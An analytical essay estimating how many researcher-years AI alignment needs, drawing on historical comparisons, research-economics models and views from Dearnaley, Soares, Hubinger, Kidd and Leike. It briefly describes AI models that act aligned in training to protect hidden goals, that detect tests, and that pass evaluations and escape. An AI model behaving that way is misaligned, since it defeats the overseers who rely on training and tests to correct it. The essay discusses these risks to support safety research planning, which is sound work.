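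The list in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* can be used to check the first row. If every technical organisation had always had as many staff as it has now, they would have put in about 3,500 person-years by the end of 2025. That is probably too high for these organisations, since most of them started small, yet Opus's lowest estimate under the same criteria is 5,000. Its range makes sense only if it also included the policy, governance and advocacy groups, which add about 2,900 on the same basis. So the bottom of Dearnaley's range is close to what the list supports for technical work. Everything above that is an allowance for people nobody has counted, and although some allowance is reasonable, a factor of seven is large.

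### How far the other fields had got

This uncertainty affects the comparison less than one might expect, because both older fields were growing fast. By Dearnaley's dates, rocketry took only about nine years to go from 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of work.

| Person-years so far | Steam engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | About 1870: safety valves in use, two laws of thermodynamics known, boiler inspections about ten years old | 1945: V-2s had flown 200 miles |
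| 10,000 | 1880–1890: close to finished | About 1950: von Braun's team had test-fired most of the captured V-2s |
| 27,000 | 1895 or later: finished or nearly so | About 1954: the American Redstone had flown 200 miles and crashed |

Dearnaley judges alignment harder than steam engine safety. An optimist could perhaps say that alignment is where steam safety was in 1870, with the outline of a solution coming into view and 75 to 88% of the detailed work still to do. Dearnaley thinks this is a stretch, and it also requires the lowest estimate of the work so far. With either of the higher estimates, the same comparison would mean that alignment is nearly finished, which hardly anyone in the field believes. The research figures without the inspectors also support his judgment, since 10,000 person-years is already more than steam safety's whole research effort.

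The comparison with rocketry is weaker. Dearnaley feels that alignment is further along than rocketry was even in 1954, when most informed observers would have put a Moon landing decades or generations away. As evidence, he points out that stock market investors are betting heavily on companies being able to build AGI and control it, while nobody was making a comparable bet on rockets. But investors may be confident that AGI will be powerful and profitable without knowing much about alignment. The informed observers of 1954 were also badly wrong, since the first landing was only 15 years away. Given that error, one researcher's sense that alignment is further along is weak evidence that it needs less work than Apollo did.

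Dearnaley doubts that alignment is as hard as P vs. NP. The comparison is easier to accept, he says, if you believe that much of the present work won't carry over to superintelligence and that success requires an abstract advance that few people, if any, are working on. He thinks safety more often comes from adding precautions and fixing faults until the result is good enough, as in aviation or nuclear power. But he concedes that aviation also needed aerodynamics first, and that alignment may lack a comparable science.

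Such a gap is most likely in the control of systems much smarter than people. Many researchers fear that current methods will stop working there and that people won't be clever enough to invent new ones. Dearnaley responds that he knows how oxytocin and other brain chemicals influence him and suspects he could have resisted them, yet he is happily married. Google likewise keeps very clever engineers with money, interesting work and comfortable offices, and the engineers fully understand these incentives. These examples show that a motive can survive being understood. They are weaker evidence about how to create one, because Google doesn't have to make its engineers want money. Dearnaley himself sees a "vast and dangerous gap" between his experience and a safe test on a superintelligence.

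### From 10% to a forecast

To estimate how much of the work is done, Dearnaley surveyed what had changed since mid-2022, when Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Some of the worries no longer seemed to apply. For example, nobody could write out human values as a formula for training an AI, but language models learn to understand them well from text. Researchers have also made progress. In February 2025 a paper described emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in general. By June, large research teams had published three papers explaining the effect and how to reverse it.

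His answer was "about 10%, maybe 20% if you discount grunt-work", by which he meant painstaking work that AI might soon be able to do under supervision. He wished he could offer more than a gut feeling, but he was fairly certain the figure was not yet 40%.

He then projected it forward using McAleese's growth rate, rounded to 20%. A field that grows 20% a year is 2.5 times as large after five years. If it has always grown at that rate, the total work done since it began also becomes 2.5 times as large. So if 10% of the work is done now, 25% would be done in five years, and 20% would become 50%.

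If growth rose to 50% a year straight away, headcount would be 7.6 times as large in five years, but the total work done would be only four times as large. The total lags behind because it includes the years of slower growth. The formula from the first section gives the same result. With today's headcount as the unit:

work done so far = 1 / ln(1.2) ≈ 5.5 years' worth

work in the next five years = (1.5^5 − 1) / ln(1.5) ≈ 16.3 years' worth

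The sum is 21.8, about four times 5.5. On this path, 10% becomes 40% and 20% becomes 80%. The last column below shows the result of continuing the same calculation until the work is finished.

| Done now | Yearly growth | Done in five years | Years until finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 12.6 |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 7.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 8.8 |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 5.7 |

None of these combinations meets a five-year deadline. If 10% of the work is done, the field would have to slightly more than double every year, or AI would have to make researchers about six times as productive on average while headcount kept growing at 20% a year. Dearnaley wants AI to help but not to do the job unsupervised, which he compares to letting a possible fox design the hen-house. He proposes aiming for 50% growth and buying more time if possible. Whether 50% growth is feasible is a separate question.

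The projection also assumes a fairly large field today. It needs about 1,800 FTEs for 10,000 person-years to equal 5.5 years of work at the present headcount. That is a little below Kidd's 2,000 to 4,000 for all of AI safety, but more than twice the roughly 770 that McAleese's trend for technical researchers gives for the end of 2026. If the field had done 10,000 person-years of work but had only 770 people now, growth of 20% a year would take it from 10% of the work needed to 16% in five years, rather than the projected 25%.

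### The total behind the percentage

Dearnaley's figures imply a total for the work that alignment needs, though he does not estimate one himself. If 10,000 person-years was a tenth of the work, the total is about 100,000 person-years. This is close to the 125,000 in the Manhattan calculation, although correcting that figure for the rise and fall in spending reduced it to 58,000. Finishing the remaining 90,000 person-years in three years would take 1,000 researchers with Kidd's 30-fold speed-up, while finishing in five years with no speed-up would take 18,000.

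The match with the Manhattan Project is probably a coincidence. The Manhattan figure comes from guesses about the project's staff, and the other comes from dividing an uncertain estimate of the person-years worked so far by a gut feeling about what fraction of the work is done. Across Dearnaley's full ranges, the implied total runs from 18,000 person-years (if 3,600 have been worked and 20% is done) to 270,000 (if 27,000 have been worked and 10% is done). The low end is within his range for steam engine safety, which he thinks is the easier problem. The high end is a third of Kidd's total for Apollo.

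The percentage may also measure something other than labour. If nearly all the work so far was conceptual, and it amounts to 10% of the whole job and 20% of the conceptual part, then detailed work makes up half of the total. Boiler inspection alone was more than two thirds of the work on steam safety. If routine work were as large a share of alignment, 20% of the conceptual part would be only about 5% of the whole, and the total would double to around 200,000 person-years. Dearnaley expects a long final stage in which researchers basically know what to do but still have to keep reducing the chance of failure.

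There is also a reason to lower the estimate. A reader commented on the post that a person-year of research achieves more now than it did in the 1800s or 1900s, because results spread faster, tools are better, and researchers can run alignment experiments cheaply. Dearnaley agreed but thought he had already allowed for this, since his 10% was based overwhelmingly on progress in the last five years or so. In a field growing 20% a year, about 60% of the work falls in the last five years. If 6,000 person-years produced the whole 10%, the remaining 90% would take 54,000 person-years at the same rate, and the field would be 35% done in five years.

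His reply defends the projection better than the ranking. Higher modern productivity makes alignment look harder relative to steam engines and rockets, though the reader thought it was good news. If one person-year now is worth three from the 1940s, alignment's 10,000 person-years should be compared with 30,000 in rocketry, which moves the comparison from 1950 to the mid-1950s. Rocket engineers had achieved more by then, which weakens the case that alignment is easier than Apollo.

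It is also unclear how much of the progress came from alignment labour. Dearnaley attributes some of his optimism to lucky breaks and to the properties of language models. The companies that trained those models weren't trying to solve Yudkowsky's problems. Such luck may not continue, and hiring more alignment researchers won't produce it.

The reader doubted that better modelling was worth the trouble, since the uncertainty would still be huge and the answer would almost certainly be to go faster or, preferably, pause. Another commenter called the post one of the best attempts to work through the difficulty of alignment. Dearnaley said writing it had encouraged him to put more effort into mentoring and field-building.

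### Whether the easy part came first

Extrapolating from past progress works only if the remaining work resembles the work already done. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger doubts that it does, so he still considers an Apollo level of difficulty possible. He thinks current models are fairly well aligned and is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P vs. NP, though he thinks it could be close.

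He argues that when people can read what a model did and tell whether it was acceptable, they can find a fault, fix it and check the result. This was still possible with the models of late 2025, although the records were sometimes so long that people needed AI help to read them. Once a model does things its overseers cannot understand, they lose this feedback, so success with today's models is limited evidence about how hard it will be to supervise smarter ones.

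Hubinger also separates three ways in which training might produce a misaligned model, and he now thinks one of them is less likely. In early 2024 he gave a 5 to 10% chance that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself create a catastrophic problem. He has since lowered this to 1 to 5%, because larger pre-trained models have continued to be predictors rather than systems with their own goals. Dearnaley counts this kind of good news, but Hubinger never expected most of the danger to come from pre-training.

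He had given a 10 to 15% chance to a second danger, that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, would bring out a harmful character the model had learned to imitate. Researchers have seen this happen, but the cases so far were easy to catch because the models wrote their bad intentions into their visible reasoning or behaved badly in staged tests. More capable models may hide such a character better, and Hubinger already sees signs that models are getting better at noticing tests.

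The largest share, 20 to 25%, went to training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. This training rewards gathering money and influence, so enough of it could produce a system with lasting goals. Such a system would have a reason to act aligned in order to keep its goals, and training that rewards only good behaviour would then no longer correct it. Hubinger thought developers had done too little training on long tasks for the problem to have appeared. He wants researchers to create it deliberately in small models they can study safely, partly to learn whether the danger is real.

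If Hubinger is right, Dearnaley's 10% may be 10% of the easier part. Their views are still close, since both place themselves near the "Anthropic" curve on Olah's diagram and Dearnaley tells his readers to read Hubinger's essay. They differ mainly in how much they infer from recent success. Dearnaley takes it as a sign of how much work is left, while Hubinger thinks it is weak evidence about the problems that would make alignment an Apollo-sized task.

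*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks possible worlds by which techniques would be enough to align transformative AI. The levels are ordered, but the distances between them are undefined, so they cannot be converted into person-years. Improving a technique that works only at the easy levels is real progress if alignment is easy, but may be worth almost nothing if it is hard. It can even do harm, because some strategies that an easy world requires would be dangerous in a hard one. A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, says there is no consensus on which kind of world we live in.

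### Why steam-engine difficulty could be enough

In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (January 2026), Michael Dickens thinks Hubinger is too relaxed about the easy end of the scale. Hubinger had said he didn't expect AI developers to fail if alignment was only as hard as building the steam engine. Dickens bases his hypothetical engineer of 1765 on Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who spent four years on the first steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, and Cugnot allegedly drove it into a wall.

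Dickens describes two ways AI could cause extinction even if alignment is easy. A developer might align a model that is not quite dangerous, scale it up to superintelligence, and find that the same techniques fail in ways a little tinkering would have fixed. By then the new system might have passed its evaluations and escaped. Or the developer might know exactly what to do but skip it for fear that a competitor would overtake it. Dickens's off-the-cuff estimate is that misaligned AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone even if alignment is easy and the techniques carry over to superintelligence.

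Some commenters on the essay thought Dickens had misread the scale. One argued that a charitable reading of Olah's diagram already includes the danger of having only one try, so a world where this was a serious obstacle would not count as steam-engine difficulty. Another thought the label must refer to worlds where developers don't have to get everything right the first time. This commenter reasoned that developers will train many models slightly weaker than superintelligence before they reach it, so the final advance could be small.

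The objection about labels is fair, but the danger also affects Dearnaley's arithmetic. Engineers made steam safe over two centuries in which boilers kept exploding, and they could learn from each explosion. The estimate of 15,000 to 30,000 person-years assumes those lessons. A field that cannot risk the last few explosions would need extra work to find the same faults in advance, and the steam figures don't show how much. More researchers could do that work, but they would be little help against a developer who already had the solution and chose not to use it.

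### Difficulty as years of delay

Another proposal measures difficulty in calendar time instead of labour. It starts with the number of years humanity would need to build aligned AGI if nobody built AGI until they were more than 95% confident it was safe. It then divides that by the number of years until AGI arrives in the world as it is. A ratio of 1 means safety causes no delay, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the wait. The proposal puts people who dismiss the problem at about 1 and the leading AI companies at 1.1 to 1.5. It says many researchers at places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, give substantial weight to 2 or more. These figures are the author's readings of the groups' views, not numbers the groups have published.

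Dearnaley's projection can be converted to the same measure by treating "finished" as 95% confidence. If AGI is five years away, the work takes 1.1 to 2.5 times as long as the time available, depending on which of his four combinations of progress and growth is used. That range runs from the companies' optimistic view to well past a doubling of the wait. If AGI is 20 years away, the upper end of the range he works with, the work finishes in time under all four combinations and the ratio is 1. The measure therefore helps in deciding how long a delay to ask for, but it changes with the forecast for AGI even if alignment itself is no harder.

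It also suggests that finding out how hard alignment is would be easier than solving it, for instance by turning the rival views into predictions about present-day systems. A commenter described an implicit strategy for finding out, which Olah might not endorse: solve the easy parts, move on to harder ones, and watch the rate of progress. Dearnaley does something similar with numbers. The commenter thought the strategy would work only if researchers could be sure they were really solving the problems and no single missing piece could block everything else.

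Dearnaley suggests that even an unfinished solution to alignment could be useful. If researchers were 40 or 80% done, they might be able to show convincingly that superintelligence was still too dangerous to build, and so help win an enforceable international pause. In his sketch of their argument, the pause would last until the world could put roughly as much work into AI safety as went into the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme.

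## The case that more researchers do not shorten the work

Kidd and Dearnaley both assume that a larger field finishes sooner, roughly in proportion to its size. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts this. In a 2023 forum post, he wrote that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". Researchers stack, in his sense, if quadrupling a team of highly skilled people lets it finish in about a quarter of the time.

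Soares saw each newcomer with enough vision to lead research set off in a new direction. Yudkowsky's research programme and that of Paul Christiano, another well-known theorist, gained nothing from each other, and neither went faster when John Wentworth arrived with a third. A leader sometimes finds one or two people who see the problem the same way, and Soares thought that their help, along with other support, might double the leader's speed. But he had tried several ways to get people who could lead research to work in the same direction, and all of them had failed.

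Soares argues that there are a great many possible approaches to alignment, that few people have an intuition that could guide them to a solution, and that any two who do will probably have different ones. He doesn't think anyone is doing something wrong. Other sciences began the same way, and later generations followed whichever founders had found something good. His worry is that alignment has a deadline. In his toy model, every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study, so the field finishes 30 years after the first leader began, however many others join. Soares grants that real approaches take different lengths of time, so more people should bring the finish forward a little. He also suspects that the first generation may be unable to see the approach that works, because finding it may take people who grew up with the failures of earlier attempts.

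### Work that takes calendar time

Soares made a related argument in *A note about differential technological development* (2022), using a hypothetical in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 consist of five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that extra people can't speed up.

With five years left, the simplest headcount formula gives 200 researchers. In Soares's model no number is enough, because the four long pieces would be only a fifth done. With 25 years left, 40 people could finish everything, four of them on the long pieces and 36 on the rest, but even 4,000 people could not finish sooner.

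He used the model to argue against researchers who make AI more capable and justify it by saying their work helps alignment even more. In the model, if AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if the field gets all 900 divisible person-years in return.

The numbers are invented, and they rest on Soares's reading of the history of science. He thinks fields often build on slightly wrong concepts and train a generation in them. Then someone who knows the machinery, and is young enough to see the problem afresh, replaces the concepts. If alignment has to go through this three times, he doesn't expect a field of any size to do it in five years. One commenter agreed that new intellectual fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature, and couldn't think of one that anyone had sped up. The commenter estimated that alignment was 10 to 15 years old, which would leave another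 15 to 30 years. Another commenter objected that machine learning clearly doesn't need decades to develop its concepts, so it would be odd if making it safe did.

### Buying time instead of hiring

If this argument is right, money and influence are better spent on delaying AGI than on recruitment. A delay also helps on the ordinary view. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* explains that if people are already working to reduce a risk, they get more done when the technology arrives later. The two views differ on how much a delay helps. In the simplest formula, moving the deadline from five years to six has the same effect as adding 20% more staff, whereas in Soares's toy model no amount of hiring can replace the missing years.

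Under that model, though, a short delay helps only if the field happens to be close to finishing. If the longest piece of work takes 25 years, six years is as useless as five. The argument therefore supports a long pause much better than a series of short ones.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares calls humanity's prospects quite dim without a science of artificial minds, but he expects such a science to make AI more powerful well before it lets anyone align it. Hiring more researchers could therefore bring AGI sooner.

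A commenter replied that if Soares is right, everyone is probably doomed, so it makes sense to plan for the case where he is wrong and more research helps. This is a good reason to keep hiring if nobody can delay AGI. If a delay is possible, it would help more than hiring would if Soares is right, and it would still be useful if he is wrong.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks ran IBM's System/360 computer project and then the design of its operating system. Drawing on that experience, he argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that the man-month is a dangerous unit for estimating a job. Multiplying the number of people by the number of months gives the cost of the work but not the progress made.

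In The Mythical Man-Month, Fred Brooks wrote that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task and never need to talk to one another, as in picking cotton. Bearing a child takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. With most software, people can split up the work but must train newcomers and fit the parts together. The time spent on training rises in proportion to the number of workers. The time spent on coordination can rise faster, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Eventually a new worker creates more coordination work than they contribute in labour, and the job takes longer.

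*The Mythical Man-Month* gives the example of a 12-person-month job that three people are meant to finish in four months. The first month's work takes two months, which leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people, but one of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people work on the job that month. At least seven person-months of work then remain for five people to do in the final month. To finish on time, the manager would have had to add four people instead of two, and even that ignores the work lost in dividing up the job again. Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though Brooks admitted that this was an outrageous oversimplification.

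Brooks's law applies only loosely to alignment. His newcomers joined with two months left, and everyone was building parts of one program. Most alignment groups don't have to fit their results together, so a field of 600 people doesn't need to maintain 180,000 working relationships. Training matters more than coordination. Suppose a new researcher takes a year to become useful and uses half of an experienced colleague's time that year. The new researcher must then work another six months to make up for the colleague's lost time. On these assumptions, hiring anyone in the last 18 months before AGI reduces the total work done.

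Brooks's conclusion is closer to Soares's. How many months a project takes depends on the steps that must be done in order, and the number of independent subtasks limits how many people can work on it. A manager can plan for fewer people and more months, but cannot shorten the schedule by adding people.

### The parallel exponent

Economists model the same problem with an exponent. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research differs from manufacturing. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by doing everything twice, whereas two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery between them.

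The usual formula is one that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the Jones law of motion, after a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research input (such as the number of researchers), and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances. The parallel exponent λ measures how much extra input speeds up progress at a given moment.

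If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0, adding researchers makes no difference. If λ is 0.5, the rate of progress grows as the square root of the number of researchers, so making ten times as much progress per year takes a hundred times as many researchers.

| λ | Progress with ten times the people | People needed for ten times the progress |
|---|---|---|
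| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 316 times |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 100,000 times |

Published values span the whole table. Davidson's model of AI progress uses 0.7. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled earlier studies and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Studies that measured research by labour, the relevant measure for headcount planning, tended to find higher values.

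Erdil and colleagues got their most precise estimate from Stockfish, an open-source chess program with detailed records of its progress from 2013 to 2024. They found a λ of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. However, they measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on the project's testing platform, not the number of people. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still uses about 0.4 for human labour. It multiplies this by 0.35 to allow for the loose link between spending and labour, which gives 0.14 for money. At that value, spending ten times as much makes progress only 38% faster.

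Erdil and colleagues estimated 1.33 for the US economy as a whole, with a standard error of 0.82. Taken literally, that means extra researchers help more than proportionally, but the data could not rule out zero. Their central estimates for four areas of software, including computer vision, were between 1.3 and 2.1, with ranges that together ran from about 0.2 to 11.

Better estimates of λ are hard to get because research and technology have usually both grown steadily. US productivity rose 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research input rose 5.15%. Such steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β, here about 0.27. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 fits, and so does a λ of 0.2 with a β of 0.7. Ten times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.6 times as fast if λ is 0.2. Erdil and colleagues calculated that the 67 years of data were worth about three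 data points for telling the exponents apart. The best-known figure for β in the US economy, 3.1, depends on assuming that λ is 1, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) acknowledges.

### What the exponent does to a headcount

The example in the first section called for 2,400 people over five years, four times the 600 in McAleese's count. If a person-year means the progress one researcher makes in a year in today's field, the field has to progress four times as fast as it does now. With a λ of 0.5, that takes 16 times as many people, or 9,600. With a λ of 0.4 it takes 19,200 people, and with a λ of 0.2 it takes more than 600,000.

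When the total amount of work is borrowed from another project, the correction can lower the estimate instead of raising it. Apollo's 810,000 person-years came from a workforce that Kidd put at 90,000, so they already include the duplication and meetings of a huge organisation. In his calculation, three years at 30 times the speed are worth 90 years, ten times as long as Apollo took, so the field needs only a tenth of Apollo's rate of progress before the speed-up. If λ is 0.5, progress grows with the square root of the number of people, and a tenth of the rate needs a hundredth of the workforce, or 900 people rather than his 9,000.

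Suppose instead that the 810,000 person-years are years of work at the pace of today's much smaller field. Progress then has to be 18 times as fast as it is with 500 people, which takes 324 times as many people, or 162,000. W and λ are the same in both answers. A planner who borrows a total in person-years therefore also needs to know the size of the team it was based on, and none of the estimates in the earlier sections accounts for this.

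Trammell thinks that even a low λ is too optimistic for very large teams, because under the formula, enough people could achieve any rate of progress. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He argues that at any given time a field can use only so much research effort, and that only better tools and organisation raise that limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also warns that the standard equations may fail for extremely large amounts of research labour.

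### Research leads and management

In a 2023 memo, Kidd drew the opposite lesson from a shortage of time. AGI might come before the existing teams could finish, so he wanted more teams working in parallel on independent agendas. He thought each alignment organisation should stay small, because one that outgrows its research managers loses its focus.

He believed the main shortage was of research leads, people who can set a direction and supervise others. Contributors, who carry out set projects, are cheaper and easier to train because a bootcamp with ordinary machine-learning tutors can teach them. As evidence he pointed to Redwood Research, which had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. After a long hiring freeze, MIRI, Soares's own organisation, took on one new lead and immediately hired five people.

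This is compatible with Soares's guess that support might double a leader's speed. If the doubling takes three helpers, four people make twice the progress of one, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5. If it takes nine helpers, λ is 0.3. Both values are within the published range. On either account, the number of leads matters more than the total headcount. Kidd and Soares disagree about whether another lead adds a chance of succeeding in time or just another approach that would take too long. The current shortage of mentors limits how quickly Kidd's plan could work, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

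Some commenters on Soares's post blamed the management of the research rather than the problem itself. One thought nobody should have expected speed to grow in proportion to the number of people, since a million workers can't build a nuclear power plant a thousand times faster than a thousand can. In this commenter's view, professional managers who quadruple a team work very hard in the hope of halving the time, and a good researcher without management training should expect to fail repeatedly at doing the same. Halving the time with four times the people again corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

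Another commenter blamed incentives. Academics have to build on earlier work because journals won't publish a reinvention, even a slightly more elegant one. On the forums where much alignment research appears, people get more credit for creating their own framework.

Experiments with AI agents provide some evidence that assigning tasks matters. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), parallel AI workers tried to improve software that reads XML files, and an "Advisor" agent proposed a different task for each. When the researchers withheld these instructions, all three workers in one run added the same feature, and none improved the score. Later in that run, two workers submitted code files that were identical except for one label. Soares has the reverse problem, because his researchers never choose the same task. A manager can fix duplication by assigning tasks, but it is much harder to assign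 a theorist to an approach she thinks is hopeless.

Leaders who don't collaborate can still help one another. A commenter observed that someone who enters the field late can choose a direction more quickly by reading what earlier people tried, including what failed. This shortens later researchers' work, but only after earlier researchers have finished something.

### Many attempts at once

Soares's toy model gives every path the same length, but one commenter suggested making the lengths random. If each approach takes 30 years on average and is equally likely to succeed at any moment (an exponential distribution), the first of n independent approaches succeeds after 30/n years on average. Ten leaders working separately would finish in three years on average, as fast as ten whose efforts added up perfectly.

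This is as extreme as Soares's version, because it allows someone to solve alignment in their first month. A compromise is to give every path a minimum of 15 years plus a random period that averages another 15. The first of ten leaders would then finish after 16.5 years on average, and the first of a thousand after just over 15. More independent attempts shorten the random period before the first success, but not the 15-year minimum.

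If the deadline is fixed, a planner can ask instead how likely it is that anyone succeeds in time. When each of n independent attempts has probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 5%. If attempts are independent, the chance that 20 all fail is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. With 100 attempts, it is over 99%. But if every path takes 25 years and AGI arrives in five, p is zero and more attempts don't help.

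Attempts are rarely independent, because researchers share beliefs that may be false. Let q be the probability that every attempt relies on the same fatal mistake. The chance of at least one success becomes:

(1 − q) × (1 − (1 − p/(1 − q))^n)

Dividing p by 1 − q keeps each attempt's own chance at 5%, so that only the overlap between attempts changes.

| Attempts | No shared mistake | 50% chance of one | 80% chance of one |
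|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 20% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 20% |

In the last column, going from 20 attempts to 100 adds almost nothing. One extra attempt that avoided the shared belief and had its own 5% chance of success would add four percentage points. This is why Kidd wanted agendas that would fail for different reasons. Trammell makes a similar point about AI researchers, whose biases are closely correlated, by suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. In this model, Soares's observation is partly good news, because leaders who work in different directions are less likely to share a blind spot.

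The formula also assumes that people can recognise which attempt worked. Kidd's memo says alignment has little ground truth compared with most of science and engineering. If one failed attempt in ten looks like a success, 20 attempts produce on average one real solution and about two false ones. A developer who couldn't tell them apart would pick a false one more often than not.

### Which alignment work can people divide?

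Soares's rule of thumb is that research is easier to divide the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, and more serial the more it depends on having the right concepts. His clearest example of divisible work is studying an artificial mind in detail, which a large number of people could do together if they had good enough tools.

Evaluations of existing models fit the rule best. One group can test a model for deception while another tests whether it helps people build weapons, and neither has to wait for the other. Some testing tools are also designed to run many trials at once. One is Petri, which is subtitled "Parallel exploration of risky interactions" in the references of *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026).

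Experiments are harder to divide among researchers. A laboratory can train many small models at once, but each training run is a sequence of steps, and researchers often need one result before they know what to try next. Some experiments also can't begin until a suitable model exists. If Hubinger is right that the hardest problems will come from training on long real-world tasks, even a larger field can't study them until someone trains a model that way, although the small test models he proposes would let people start earlier.

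*AgentRxiv* (2025) compares three automated laboratories of AI researchers working in parallel with a single one. The three reached higher accuracy sooner, but together they cost $280 instead of $92, and they sometimes tested similar ideas before seeing each other's results. A field with a close deadline and plenty of money might accept that trade.

A commenter on Soares's 2022 post suggested that some steps in interpretability must come in order, such as finding out how to interpret a transformer (the design behind today's language models) at all. But once a method exists, many people can apply it to different parts of a model.

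Another commenter on that post argued that Soares took his examples from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering speeds up a great deal in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, but that an enormous number of engineers could help in parallel once someone has worked out how to do it in principle. On this account, a calculation based on the Manhattan Project could be about right, but only for the years after the conceptual breakthrough.

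According to the forum post *PSA*, little current work is unarguably a direct attempt to solve the alignment of superintelligence, though much of the rest aims at it indirectly. If the serial steps are in the direct work, most researchers today are doing work that could have started later, while the steps that determine the finishing date have hardly begun.

### Evidence that could settle it

Trammell proposes measuring the limit with AI agents. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This could show the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise it. The result would apply most directly to AI researchers working on problems with a clear score, which are the easy problems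 in alignment.

The history of science could help with the conceptual part. A reader of Soares's post suggested listing important discoveries and checking whether each came from a long chain of steps or from many people searching at once. The list would need to include failures. One commenter recalled that brilliant minds working together had been incredibly successful, and another replied with a list of large projects that weren't, including Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme.

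Alignment researchers explained emergent misalignment within about four months, so at least some experimental questions in the field don't need much serial time. McAleese's totals for the number of researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, which should have doubled the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raised it by only 15% if λ is 0.2. Nobody has a measure of alignment progress good enough to tell these apart, and steady growth in the field would obscure λ anyway, as it does in the US economy. A sudden change would be more informative, for example if a company tripled the staff on one well-defined safety problem and kept the staff on a similar one the same.

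## The case that AI systems will do most of the work

Even if extra people add little, AI may still help alignment research finish sooner, because speeding up one researcher is different from hiring another. Most of the estimates so far treat AI help as a multiplier on human work. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, proposed a larger role for AI, in which people build a system good enough to do alignment research and AI then does most of the remaining work. The number of human researchers would matter mainly until that system existed.

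### From a minimal product to an automated researcher

Leike set out the idea in March 2022 in "A minimal viable product for alignment", a post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that customers can use. Under Leike's plan, researchers would build a system just capable and trustworthy enough to help them find better alignment techniques, use those techniques to align a more capable system, and repeat. This process would replace trying to solve alignment once and for all.

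OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team led by Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from that month, describes the goal as solving alignment for superintelligence within four years. The team planned to work out how to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when both leaders left.

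Leike explained his optimism in another 2023 interview, with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He thinks evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. If a good idea takes a month to find but only a day to recognise, a few people can direct a great deal of AI labour. But AI will mostly produce papers that nobody has time to judge if recognising a good idea takes nearly as long as finding one.

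The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the plan at length in 2025. His term "alignment MVP" means AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He used to judge how hard alignment was by how hard it would be for humans alone to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. He now considers that the wrong question, because an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence and could help with the rest of the work. If people can build an aligned superintelligence alone, they can also build the MVP and have far more labour to finish the job. They might also manage to build an MVP even if they could never have built an aligned superintelligence by themselves.

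On this view, a planner has to estimate different things. Let M be the part of the remaining work that comes before the alignment MVP. Let c be the time people spend directing and checking AI research, as a fraction of the time they would have needed to do it themselves. Then:

human person-years = M / s + c × (W − D − M)

Suppose 90,000 person-years of work remain, as Dearnaley's figures imply. Suppose also, for illustration, that 5,000 of them come before the MVP and that AI already doubles researchers' output. Reaching the MVP then takes 2,500 person-years of human time. If people can check the MVP's work in 2% of the time they would need to do it themselves, checking the remaining 85,000 person-years of work adds 1,700, and 840 researchers could finish everything in five years. If checking takes 20% as long, finishing in five years requires 3,900 researchers. So headcount matters little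 only if the MVP is fairly close and its work is easy to check.

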